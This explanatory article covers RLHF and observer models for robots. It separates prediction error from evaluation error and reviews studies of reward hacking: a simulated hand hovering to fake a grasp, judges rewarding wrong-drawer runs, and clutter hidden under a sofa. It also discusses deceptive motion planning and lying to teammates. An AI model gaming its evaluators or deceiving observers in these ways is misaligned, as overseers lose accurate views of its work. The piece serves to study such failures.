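# Optimising a robot for a human observer's perceived utility, and the gap between looking good and doing well

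## True performance, perceived performance and the steps between them

Many robots and other AI systems are trained on ratings from a human observer, who watches the system work or looks at the result. A training procedure then changes the system so that later ratings are higher. This directly raises perceived utility, which is how well the system seems to the observer to be doing. Perceived utility usually rises because the system has got better at its task. But the observer sees only part of what happens, and some changes raise the rating by improving only that part.

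Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot stands in the doorway each evening and rewards it for how clear the floor looks. The robot can carry the toys to their shelf or push them under the sofa. The floor looks the same from the doorway either way, and pushing takes less time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same case, in which a robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter may hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Cleaning robots are a common example in this literature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might simply close its eyes, and that one rewarded according to how much bleach it uses might pour the bleach down the drain. These are thought experiments, useful mainly because they are so simple.

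### How ratings train a machine

A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action in a given situation. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one run, including any the observer didn't see. In reinforcement learning, the robot acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its policy towards actions that brought more reward. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, a robot learning to put away a mug receives positive reward for bringing it nearer the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

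Writing a formula that gives those numbers for "a tidy room" is hard, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets them from people. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers collect human judgements, often by showing a person two runs and asking which is better. They fit a reward model, a program that predicts those judgements. Then they train the policy by reinforcement learning against the reward model, which can score far more runs than any person could watch. In practice, they repeat these steps several times. The standard form dates from a 2017 algorithm by Paul Christiano and colleagues, and companies have since used it on chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

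Methods that turn comparisons between runs into numerical values usually assume that a person prefers run A to run B with probability σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where G is the value of a run, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β sets how sharply the choice follows the difference in value. With β = 1, a run with a one-point advantage is preferred 73 percent of the time, and one with a three-point advantage 95 percent. Given enough choices, a learner can infer the differences in G from these percentages.

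### From the floor to the reward model

Several steps separate the state of the room from the number used to train the robot, and each can fail on its own. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes most of these steps.

*From world to observation.* The owner watches from the doorway, where two quite different trajectories can look the same. This is partial observability. Casper and colleagues point out that a shortage of time or attention has the same effect, because someone who skims a long record has in practice seen only part of it.

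*From observation to belief.* The owner guesses what the rest of the room looks like, and a clear floor suggests that the toys are on a shelf. Even a complete view would not guarantee a correct belief. In Lang and Forré's example, a reader can see all of an attempted mathematical proof but lacks the competence to judge whether it is right. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests one reason, reporting that readers' evaluations of language-model answers followed fluency more than factual accuracy.

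*From belief to rating.* An owner may know exactly what the robot did and still rate it inaccurately. Few people can put a number on the value of a clean corner, which is why RLHF uses comparisons. Annotators paid per example also have a reason to hurry. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that people who must rate something they have no view on, such as a routine greeting, will give a rating that carries no information about their values. Its proposed remedies include an "unsure" button.

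*From rating to learned model.* A reward model is trained on a finite set of ratings and has to predict the rest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy after training may produce outputs unlike anything in the reward model's data. Reward models are one kind of observer model, which predicts a person's beliefs or ratings so that a system can optimise the prediction in place of the person's own judgement. In robotics, *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) describes an observer model that predicts how competent a moving robot looks. Learned judges can err in a consistent direction. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has finished a task on a computer, and found that two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of an incomplete task, which was also the most common error for every judge tested.

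### Two gaps that look alike

Suppose the reward model gives a high score to the evening when the toys went under the sofa. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model predicted the owner's rating correctly. The owner might have noticed a bulge in the sofa cover and rated the run low, in which case the prediction was wrong. Or the owner might have been as pleased as the model predicted, in which case the prediction was right but the owner was mistaken about the room.

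Some notation keeps them apart. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, define the true performance J of a policy as the average reward that an ideal evaluator would give its trajectories after seeing them in full. Perceived performance, J_obs, is the average reward the actual observer gives after seeing only what reaches them. Evaluation error is J_obs − J. Write M for the reward model's average score, and the total discrepancy splits in two:

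M − J = (M − J_obs) + (J_obs − J)

The first bracket is prediction error, the model's error in predicting the observer, and the second is evaluation error, the observer's error in judging the world.

More ratings shrink prediction error, though slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a language model with 70 billion parameters in place of a human rater. Much smaller reward models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and each then picked the best of up to 8,192 candidate answers. The large model's scores for these picks rose only roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grows by a factor of about 1.4 over this 500-fold range. The study treats the large model's ratings as the truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which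 studied how optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model can lower the true score, also uses a large model's ratings this way. These experiments therefore measure only prediction error. If the large model consistently misjudged some answers, the small ones would learn the same error and the measured scores would still rise.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove what happens at the limit. Assume unlimited comparisons, and assume that each trajectory always produces the same observation. The learner works back from choice percentages to differences in value, as above. But the choices came from what the observer believed, so the differences it recovers are differences in believed value, and the policy that RLHF counts as best is the one that maximises J_obs. Prediction error has gone to zero and evaluation error has not moved. (They do find one exception.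 An observer who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment has J_obs = J, and could rate the robot correctly with both eyes shut. They call this case unrealistic.)

Adding raters does little to reduce bias if they all watch from the same place. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that k judges whose biases correlate at ρ remove bias about as well as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges would. Twelve judges at ρ = 0.9 are therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges. Their chance errors still average out, to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel's verdict is much steadier than one person's but almost as biased.

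Developers can make the same mix-up when they check an automated judge against human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that this check measures the judge's agreement with the annotator rather than its correctness. Developers can correct for this if they know the human's error rates, provided that the judge's errors and the human's are independent given the true label. A judge trained on the same human's labels seems unlikely to meet that condition.

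To reduce evaluation error, the observer must see or understand more, as when an owner looks under the sofa. People disagree about how much this will help with very capable systems. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with inventing RLHF. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but by Patel's summary he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

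### When the worse policy wins

By definition J_obs equals J plus evaluation error, for every policy. Call the policy that shelves the toys "honest" and the one that hides them "staged", and suppose the staged policy is truly worse but the owner rates it at least as highly. Then

J(staged) + error(staged) ≥ J(honest) + error(honest)

and, moving terms across,

error(staged) − error(honest) ≥ J(honest) − J(staged).

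A worse policy can score higher than a better one on perceived performance only if its evaluation error exceeds the better policy's by at least the difference in their true performance. Li and colleagues state this for the policy with the best true performance and the policy with the best perceived performance. They credit Lang and colleagues, whose derivation covers any two policies.

| Policy | J | J_obs | Evaluation error |
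|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Staged | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The staged robot loses 4 points of real cleaning but gains 5 from the owner's error, so it wins by 1 point. If the hiding places had fooled the owner by only 3 points, its J_obs would have been 5 and the honest robot would have won.

An owner who overrates every policy by five points still ranks them correctly, so what matters is the difference between the two errors. A policy can also win without being overrated, if the owner underrates the alternative. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a robot that can clean either an attic or a bedroom and a kitchen. The true values are 1 and 2, but a faulty proxy reward assigns 1 and 0. The proxy can be read as an owner who inspects only the attic. That owner rates the attic correctly but underrates the other two rooms by 2 points in total, and so prefers the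 attic even though cleaning it is worth 1 point less. Lang and colleagues name two effects that training can have when the observer makes such errors. In deceptive inflation, a policy scores higher by making the observer overestimate it more. In overjustification, a policy gives up true performance to avoid being underestimated.

By the same inequality, if evaluation error varies by no more than one point across all the policies a robot could adopt, then the policy with the highest J_obs has a J within one point of the best available. Whether the error varies that little has to be tested, and the evidence on automated judges is discouraging. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared 15 of them with expert verdicts on AI agents' work. One judge accepted from 4.7 to 17.9 percent of failed runs, depending on which agent had produced them. In an exploratory analysis, all 15 judges tended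 to accept a larger share of failed runs from agents that were better at the tasks (the mean rank correlation was 0.80). If this pattern holds up, judges may accept a larger share of an agent's failures as training improves the agent.

### Selection is enough

The derivation doesn't refer to what the robot wants or knows. Researchers still call such cases "deception", often in a deliberately weak sense. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adopts "functional deception", which requires no intention or belief by the system, partly because intent is so hard to establish in a machine. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) agrees that misleading behaviour can do harm without an intentionally deceptive mechanism behind it. Showing that a model produced an output *because* it would mislead someone requires separate causal evidence.

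Staging could arise without a plan. Suppose an owner has ten robots with slightly different habits. Each evening the owner keeps the one with the clearest-looking floor and replaces the rest with near copies of it. One robot happens to turn in a way that nudges toys towards the sofa. Its floor looks a little better, so its habit spreads, and later copies that nudge harder leave floors that look better still.

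Arbuzov notes that among equally good candidates, the one with the highest rating is the one with the largest error in its favour. If there are ten candidates and the rating errors have a standard deviation of one point, the winner looks about 1.5 points better than it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a harsher case, in which a change makes a system worse by some amount e, its effect is measured with noise of the same size, and it is accepted only if the measurement is positive. Measurements of the accepted changes overstate their effect by 1.53e on average, so a loss of e looks like a gain of about 0.5e.

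Chance errors like these tend to disappear when someone measures again. An error tied to a behaviour recurs whenever the policy repeats that behaviour, so training can reinforce it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty automatic checkers in language-model training, finds that even systematic errors act much like noise when the policy has no way to exploit them for reward. In one experiment, programming tests that let some wrong solutions through inflated the training reward, but accuracy on fresh problems stayed the same and the share of solutions wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 training steps. Policies did change when a different behaviour could get around a checker's fault. For example, they answered in Chinese when a checker rejected English.

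## A simulated hand that only seemed to grasp a ball

Human raters can have exploitable faults too. The best-known early example dates from June 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind published an algorithm that trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a robot meant to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reproduces an animation of the hand hovering near a yellow ball.

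A camera records the direction of each object but not its distance. In the simplest camera model, a point X units to the side, Y units up and Z units away appears in the image at (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the focal length. If you halve X, Y and Z, the image point doesn't move. A hand halfway between the lens and the ball can therefore appear in the same place in the image as a hand around the ball. It will look twice as large, but a rater who has only seen this hand in short clips may not know how large it should look.

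Training strengthened whichever movements raters had favoured. The algorithm had no representation of the camera or the rater, whereas some later robots plan explicitly around an observer's viewpoint. Hovering is presumably also easier to find by chance than a real grasp, which requires the fingers to close on the ball without knocking it away.

OpenAI's researchers responded by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Raters could then tell a hand in front of the ball from a hand around it. This reduced the evaluation error, so the learning algorithm didn't need to change.

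But the researchers could add the lines only because someone had noticed the problem. The reward model couldn't have revealed it, since it had learned from raters who mistook hovering for grasping. OpenAI doesn't explain how its researchers found out. In a simulator they could have moved the camera or measured the distance from finger to ball, but someone watching a real room or vault through fixed cameras may have no second view. OpenAI also presents the lines as a remedy only for "this particular problem". The whole published account is three sentences and an animation. It's good evidence that this can happen, but not of how often. It doesn't report how many raters were fooled or how often the robot grasped the ball after the lines were added.

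### Clips, choices and a fitted reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the algorithm in detail, though their paper doesn't mention the hand. Training is a loop:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, at first more or less at random.
2. The program picks two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers.
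3. The program fits a reward model to the choices collected so far.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that it earns more predicted reward.
5. The changed policy behaves differently, which supplies fresh clips for step 2.

In practice these steps run at the same time. To fit the reward model, the program uses the comparison rule from the previous section with β = 1. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip, then

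P(person prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

The program adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under that model. Christiano and colleagues liken the predicted rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. On the usual Elo scale, one point of predicted reward corresponds to about 174 rating points.

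They also assume that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. This caps every predicted probability at 95 percent. The assumption is a sensible allowance for random slips, but it doesn't correct for a rater who mistakes a hovering hand for a grasp, because that rater will make the same choice every time and the fitted reward for hovering will rise to match.

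The method of choosing clips doesn't help correct this mistake either. The program trains several reward models on different samples of the raters' choices and prioritises pairs of clips on which the models disagree. If raters consistently mistake hovering for grasping, the models will tend to agree about it, and the program will be less likely to show raters such clips again.

The algorithm needed little human time. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for Atari games. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, for a total of between 30 minutes and 5 hours. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and roughly 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and thought the backflip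 it produced was much less elegant.

On the eight standard robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. This result is weaker evidence about evaluation error than it might seem, because the researchers had removed the original tasks' penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints, which a person watching a video can't see. Everything that still counted was more or less visible, so the tests couldn't have caught a policy that looked fine on video while straining its joints.

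One instruction to raters did cover things out of view. In the pendulum task, a pendulum that was visible and still up counted as better than one that had gone off the side of the screen, so a policy couldn't win that comparison by moving off screen. In the grasping task, the robot's hand was in plain view, but raters couldn't see how far it was from the ball.

### Training on early comparisons only

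Christiano and colleagues also tested training without step 5, collecting all the comparisons at the beginning and then letting the policy optimise the resulting reward model. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the same work, explains why. As the policy changes, it reaches situations on which the reward model has had no feedback. The reward model has to extrapolate, and where its estimates are too high, training steers the policy towards the overrated behaviour.

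In both the Pong failure and the simulated hand, a policy earned high predicted reward for poor performance. But the comparisons in the Pong test came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so evaluation error was zero by design and the failure was entirely prediction error.

More feedback would therefore correct only the Pong failure. A rater who sees an endless rally next to a winning shot will choose the winning shot, but more clips of the hand from the old camera angle would only reinforce the reward model's error.

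### Optimising too hard

Later researchers measured how the Pong kind of failure develops. Gao and colleagues, whose "true" score comes from a large model, optimised against smaller reward models and measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when a policy behaves exactly as it did before training and grows as its behaviour departs from that. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the true score follows

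- d(α − βd) when the system generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest;
- d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the system is no better than when it started, although the reward model's score has kept rising. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula from data with n up to 1,000, then found that it still held with n up to 60,000.

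More comparisons gave higher true scores and less over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had much the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. (They warn that this last result may depend on their settings.)

Aouad and colleagues prove, in an idealised model, that the number of comparisons limits how much optimisation can help. The best achievable gain stops growing once the KL divergence passes roughly the logarithm of that number. For a system that picks the best of n answers, the divergence is about log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing among at most about ten times as many answers.

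Fresh comparisons, the remedy from 2017, reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model in four rounds, each with new comparisons of its latest answers. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and the best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. For most methods the gains diminished after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Here too a larger model stood in for the human rater, so the study measures only prediction error.

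### Machine judges of robot success

Some developers now use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to judge a robot from video. When the robot is in a simulator, researchers can compare the model's judgment with what actually happened.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, most of them simulated, with a judge's estimate of progress as the only reward. With GPT-5 as the judge, robots reached 50 percent success on only 7 tasks. General-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly by giving high scores to robots that had achieved little. The researchers reviewed 100 runs by hand and attributed 42 percent of GPT-5's failures to perceived successes that hadn't occurred. For example, such judges mistook an object hidden from view for one the robot had lifted, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. This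 is very close to what happened in 2017. *SOLE-R1* also introduces a specialised judge, trained partly on unsuccessful attempts. Perceived successes that hadn't occurred accounted for 9 percent of its failures, and robots trained with it reached 50 percent success on 24 tasks. When it failed, its scores were usually too low or too flat for the robot to learn from.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a smaller example, in which a simulated robot's predicted reward rose during training on a nut-assembly task that it never completed.

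In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that a rising success rate can hide. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a judge called Robometer, and counted how often it opened the upper drawer instead. A run counted as a wrong-drawer failure only if the middle drawer stayed shut or opened too little. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 percent of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. After training, the rates had changed as follows.

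| Reward used in training | Success (points) | Wrong drawer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's score on altered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 percent before training to 24.2 percent after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0 percent after training on the simulator's record.

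Robometer scored a successful run above a failed one 85 percent of the time, which would pass an ordinary accuracy test, but only 54 percent of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer run. Most failures were runs in which the robot achieved very little, and those are easy to score low. Average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer runs and 0.32 for all runs together. Luo and colleagues show that gentle optimisation makes an outcome more common when its average score is above that of the runs it can replace. Successes and wrong-drawer runs both averaged far above 0.32, so both became more common, and runs in which little happened became rarer.

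This measured gap between a model's score and true performance differs somewhat from the case of the simulated hand. A person watching the video could see which drawer had opened, so the error came mostly from the model mispredicting what a person would say. The source of the errors over hidden objects in *SOLE-R1* is harder to identify, because a person with the same view might have made them too.

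Luo and colleagues turn their rule into a check that developers can run before training. Developers score the untrained robot's runs and reject the judge if wrong-object runs score higher than the runs they compete with. The check's prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. They also offer a repair, which produced the last row of the table. After each run, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and sends them to Robometer. A robot that has opened the wrong drawer then gets no credit for it.

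Like the white lines, both remedies depend on someone identifying the trick first. The check needs a person or a simulator to label the wrong-object runs, and the repair only cancels credit for moving objects not mentioned in the instruction. If a gripper hovered in front of the correct drawer and the judge scored that as pulling it, the altered images would look the same as the originals and the score wouldn't change.

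## Robots that plan around what a person will infer

Many roboticists deliberately give their robots a model of the observer, which the researchers who trained the simulated hand did not do. These robots predict what a person will conclude from a movement and choose their movements accordingly.

Robots that plan around what a person will infer usually do so to help people. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, consider a person and a robot clearing a table together. They point out that most robot motion is purely functional, which suits a robot that works alone. But people who work together guess a partner's goal from the start of a reach, and if they already know the goal, they can guess how the reach will go. Someone who can tell early which bottle the robot is reaching for can pick up the other one.

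### Making a goal easy to read

Dragan and Srinivasa distinguish predictable motion, which an observer expects once they know the goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. The two can conflict. Suppose two objects stand close together and the robot has to grasp the right-hand one. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way the robot could almost as easily be reaching for the left-hand object. A reach that bows out to the right looks a little odd, but the observer can tell sooner which object the robot is reaching for.

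To compute such a reach, the robot needs an observer model. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement, and they measure inefficiency with a cost C. Let S be the hand's starting point, Q its present position, and V_G(X) the cost of the cheapest path from X to a goal G. After watching the hand move from S to Q, the modelled observer gives G the probability

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

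where P(G) is how likely G seemed beforehand. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels. What remains is V_G(S) − V_G(Q), or how much closer the hand has come to each goal.

For example, suppose cost is path length and the two objects are 10 units ahead of the hand, one 3 units to the left and the other 3 units to the right. Halfway along a straight reach for the right-hand object, the hand is 5.2 units closer to that object than at the start and 3.7 units closer to the other, so the observer gives the right-hand object a probability of 82 percent. If the hand instead swung out to a point 5 units ahead and 4 to the right, the probability at that point would be 97 percent, and the whole path would be only about 10 percent longer.

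The legibility of a path is the average probability that the observer gives the true goal G* during the movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early on because an early correct guess is more useful. The planner starts from the most efficient path and adjusts it repeatedly to raise this score. The optimisation produced exaggerated movements, which animators have long used for clarity, although nobody had programmed exaggeration into the planner.

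In a test with 432 online participants, people watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm, and stopped the video when they knew the goal. On a score that rewards early correct guesses, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at random times would score 2.5. The effect was statistically small. One reason may be that people disagree about what efficient robot motion looks like. HERB's straight reach didn't match expectations any better than its curved one, and when Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected, they got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

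Without a limit, the planner can also bend the path too far. With two goals, the score can keep rising as the path bends further out, but real observers eventually stop comparing the two objects and suspect that the robot is broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore put a ceiling on C, and tested ceilings from 10 to 320 on 297 people. Legibility peaked at 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the 320 version were less confident and less often right than those who saw the 40 version, and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object. The planner was again over-optimising, this time against a hand-built model of an observer. The ceiling works much as a KL penalty is meant to, by keeping the planner to paths for which the model still describes people.

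### An observer who sees from one side

These formulas assume that the observer knows the robot's exact position at every moment. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) drops that assumption. Its planner projects the path and the objects onto the observer's field of view, as a camera would, and measures the cost of the flattened path. Someone sitting to one side can hardly see a swing to the right, but the farther bottle appears higher in their view, so the planner swings the arm upwards instead.

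People watching a simulated robot arm named the right goal 44 percent of the time when the planner accounted for their viewpoint, compared with 20 percent when it assumed an observer who could see everything. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that from some angles the robot may have to use its head and torso as well.

The planner also handles blocked lines of sight. While the hand is behind something, the observer can only estimate its position from where it disappeared and how long ago. Changing the hidden part of the path doesn't change that estimate, so the gradient of the legibility score there is zero. The planner makes the hidden stretch straighter and puts the extra length where the observer can see it. In one test, where the obstruction had a small window, the new planner moved a dot past the window and the old planner didn't. Participants found the new planner's path significantly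 more legible.

Ignoring what the observer can't see does little harm in legible motion, because the cost C still applies to the hidden part of the path and the belief the planner promotes is true. A cleaning robot rewarded only for how the floor looks has no such cost to limit its behaviour. Nikolaidis and colleagues end by noting that planners could exploit blocked views to produce "purposefully ambiguous or deceptive motion".

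### The same formula with a false goal

A programmer can make a robot's motion deceptive by keeping the observer model and reversing the objective, so that the planner minimises the probability of the true goal. With two objects, this is the same as maximising the probability of the wrong one, the decoy. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) took this approach in *Deceptive robot motion* and ran seven studies.

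| Study | People recruited | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 novices and an animator | Drew deceptive paths for a dot | 67 percent of the novices' paths exaggerated towards the decoy |
| 2 | 240 | Guessed the dot's goal from part of its path | The planner's, a novice's and the animator's paths all misled more people than a straight one |
| 3 | 360 | Guessed again, with three planned strategies | Exaggerating misled more people than staying ambiguous or switching between goals |
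| 4 | 120 | Guessed the goal of a real robot arm | The planned path misled more people than a direct reach |
| 5 | 6 | Tried to deceive with their own arm | Three exaggerated towards the decoy |
| 6 | 12 | Played a game against the robot | Trust in the robot fell |
| 7 | 60 | Guessed the goal six times in a row | Exaggeration lost much of its effect |

In the sixth study, the robot reached for one of two bottles and the player tried to take that bottle first. After two honest rounds, the robot made a deceptive reach. Ratings from before and after that reach showed that players trusted the robot less but thought more highly of it as an opponent, and both changes remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Seven of the twelve players thought the robot had misled them on purpose. Of the other five, two attributed the movement to a programmer and three gave a mechanical explanation,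 such as the arm needing to stretch out. Trust appeared to fall further among those who saw intent, though twelve people are too few to establish this. One player's trust didn't fall because the robot had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had broken none but still trusted it less.

So a fall in trust is an unreliable sign of deception. Five of twelve people who had just watched a movement planned to deceive them didn't recognise it as the robot's own deception.

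Repetition helped people more. In the first round of the seventh study, the exaggerated path fooled everyone who saw it, and the ambiguous path fooled about 40 percent. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path was more deceptive than the exaggerated one. The best strategy overall came from game theory. The robot exaggerated towards the decoy once, then chose at random between honest and deceptive paths, and people kept believing it because it was sometimes honest.

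After each guess, these participants saw where the dot went. Goals of this kind soon become clear because the hand eventually arrives somewhere. But if a cleaning robot's owner never looks under the sofa, nothing corrects a mistaken belief that the robot cleaned there.

Learning to anticipate a robot's behaviour does not permanently protect people from its influence, because the robot can adapt too. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that change people's behaviour to do their own task better, such as a self-driving car that edges into a lane so that the driver behind gives way. Earlier planners treat the driver's response as fixed, so they lose their influence when drivers learn to speed up and close the gap. Sagheb and colleagues have the robot estimate how the person's strategy is changing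 and plan around that too. They tested this with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 people in a driving simulator. Over more than 25 interactions, the new planners kept their influence better than the earlier ones.

Dragan and colleagues give several reasons to build deceptive robots. Feints are part of most sports and make games more engaging, and a therapist may want to trick a patient into pushing harder. A robot that can calculate deceptive motion can also detect and correct motion that misleads someone by accident.

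### Misleading a teammate for the team's benefit

The therapy example raises the question of whether a cooperative robot may mislead the person it works with. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked online participants about this through a thought experiment. Two teammates are searching a building after an earthquake and can exchange only short messages. In the first scenario, one teammate falsely reports an area as searched so that the other will go where they are more useful. In the second, several piles of rubble force a long detour, and one teammate falsely reports a single blocked door because that explanation is shorter. In the third, one teammate silently blocks the other's way to make them unlock a door that both can then use.

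Forty-nine people judged these acts between two humans, 50 judged a robot doing them to a human, and 48 imagined doing them to a robot. Each group split into two camps. People were about as tolerant of a robot misleading a human as of a human doing so, and more tolerant of misleading a robot. Support fell when participants learned that the teammate would find out, though they stayed positive about giving a robot a false explanation.

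Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that the robot in these stories has the right objective, which is exactly what the team wants. Giving someone a false belief happens to be the most efficient way to achieve it. In the terms used here, the lie raises both true performance and evaluation error. But participants were told as a fact that the lie would help, whereas a real robot would have to estimate whether it would. Critics of lying for the greater good worry most about this estimate, since it depends on the system's competence and its ability to foresee the lie's effects.

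### Looking competent

A planner can also try to shape people's general impression of the robot. Walker, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Behavioral Attributions to Robot Motion During Task Execution*, observed that a robot vacuum cleaner that turns at odd moments may seem broken when it isn't. They hoped to improve such impressions by changing details of the motion that hardly affect the cleaning.

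They collected 671 sets of ratings of 126 simulated cleaning runs, all seen from above, and found that people's adjectives fell into three groups: competence, brokenness and curiosity. They then trained an observer model to predict these ratings from eleven features of a run, such as how much of the room the robot covered, how often it went over the same spot and how often it hit something.

The planner begins with a nearly ideal cleaning run and tries many small changes. It looks for the run whose predicted ratings come closest to a target, here 1.5 standard deviations above average on the chosen impression. The run must satisfy

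task cost ≤ w

where task cost counts repeated squares, collisions with small objects and patches of the bedroom left uncleaned. Walker and colleagues set w at 1, 2, 4 and 12 times the cost of the best run. They showed the results to 144 people, half of them in the original house layout and half in a new one.

Trying to make the robot look competent backfired. As the planner gave up more task performance, people rated the robot as less competent, with rank correlations of −0.26 in the old layout and −0.18 in the new one. They most often chose the run that gave up the least task performance as the most competent, and the run with twelve times the allowance as the least. With a larger allowance, the planner had sent the robot over the bedroom again and out into the rest of the house, which one participant called "wasted movement in the wrong room". A minority chose the longest run as the most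 competent because it had cleaned more of the home, but the model had predicted that more people would think that way.

Giving up performance did work for brokenness, where the correlations were 0.40 and 0.35. Curiosity ratings showed no significant trend.

In the notation of the first section, a larger allowance raised M, the model's prediction of how competent the robot would look, while J_obs and J both fell. Prediction error grew and the robot wasted effort for nothing. But each participant saw all four runs, including the best one, and Walker and colleagues suspect that this made the long runs look worse. An owner at home has no ideal run to compare. If that owner takes extra coverage for diligence, J_obs will rise as J falls, and the failure will be one of evaluation error. (Later researchers have steered service robots by predicted competence ratings.)

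### Gaining trust

People who underrate a robot can get in its way. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a robot arm had to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot could handle all of them, but inexperienced participants were afraid for the glass and took it away from the robot. The person and the robot scored points as a team.

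| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues treat trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7, which the robot estimates from what the person does. They used data from 222 people to model how trust rises after a success and falls after a failure, and how trust affects whether a person steps in. A planner that used this model moved the bottles first and the glass last, while one that ignored trust went for the glass first. In tests with 201 people online and 20 in the laboratory, teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher. People took over moving the glass 31 percent less often online and 71 percent less often in the laboratory. Average trust was about the same under both planners. The trust-aware robot did better because it reached for the glass only after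 people had seen it succeed.

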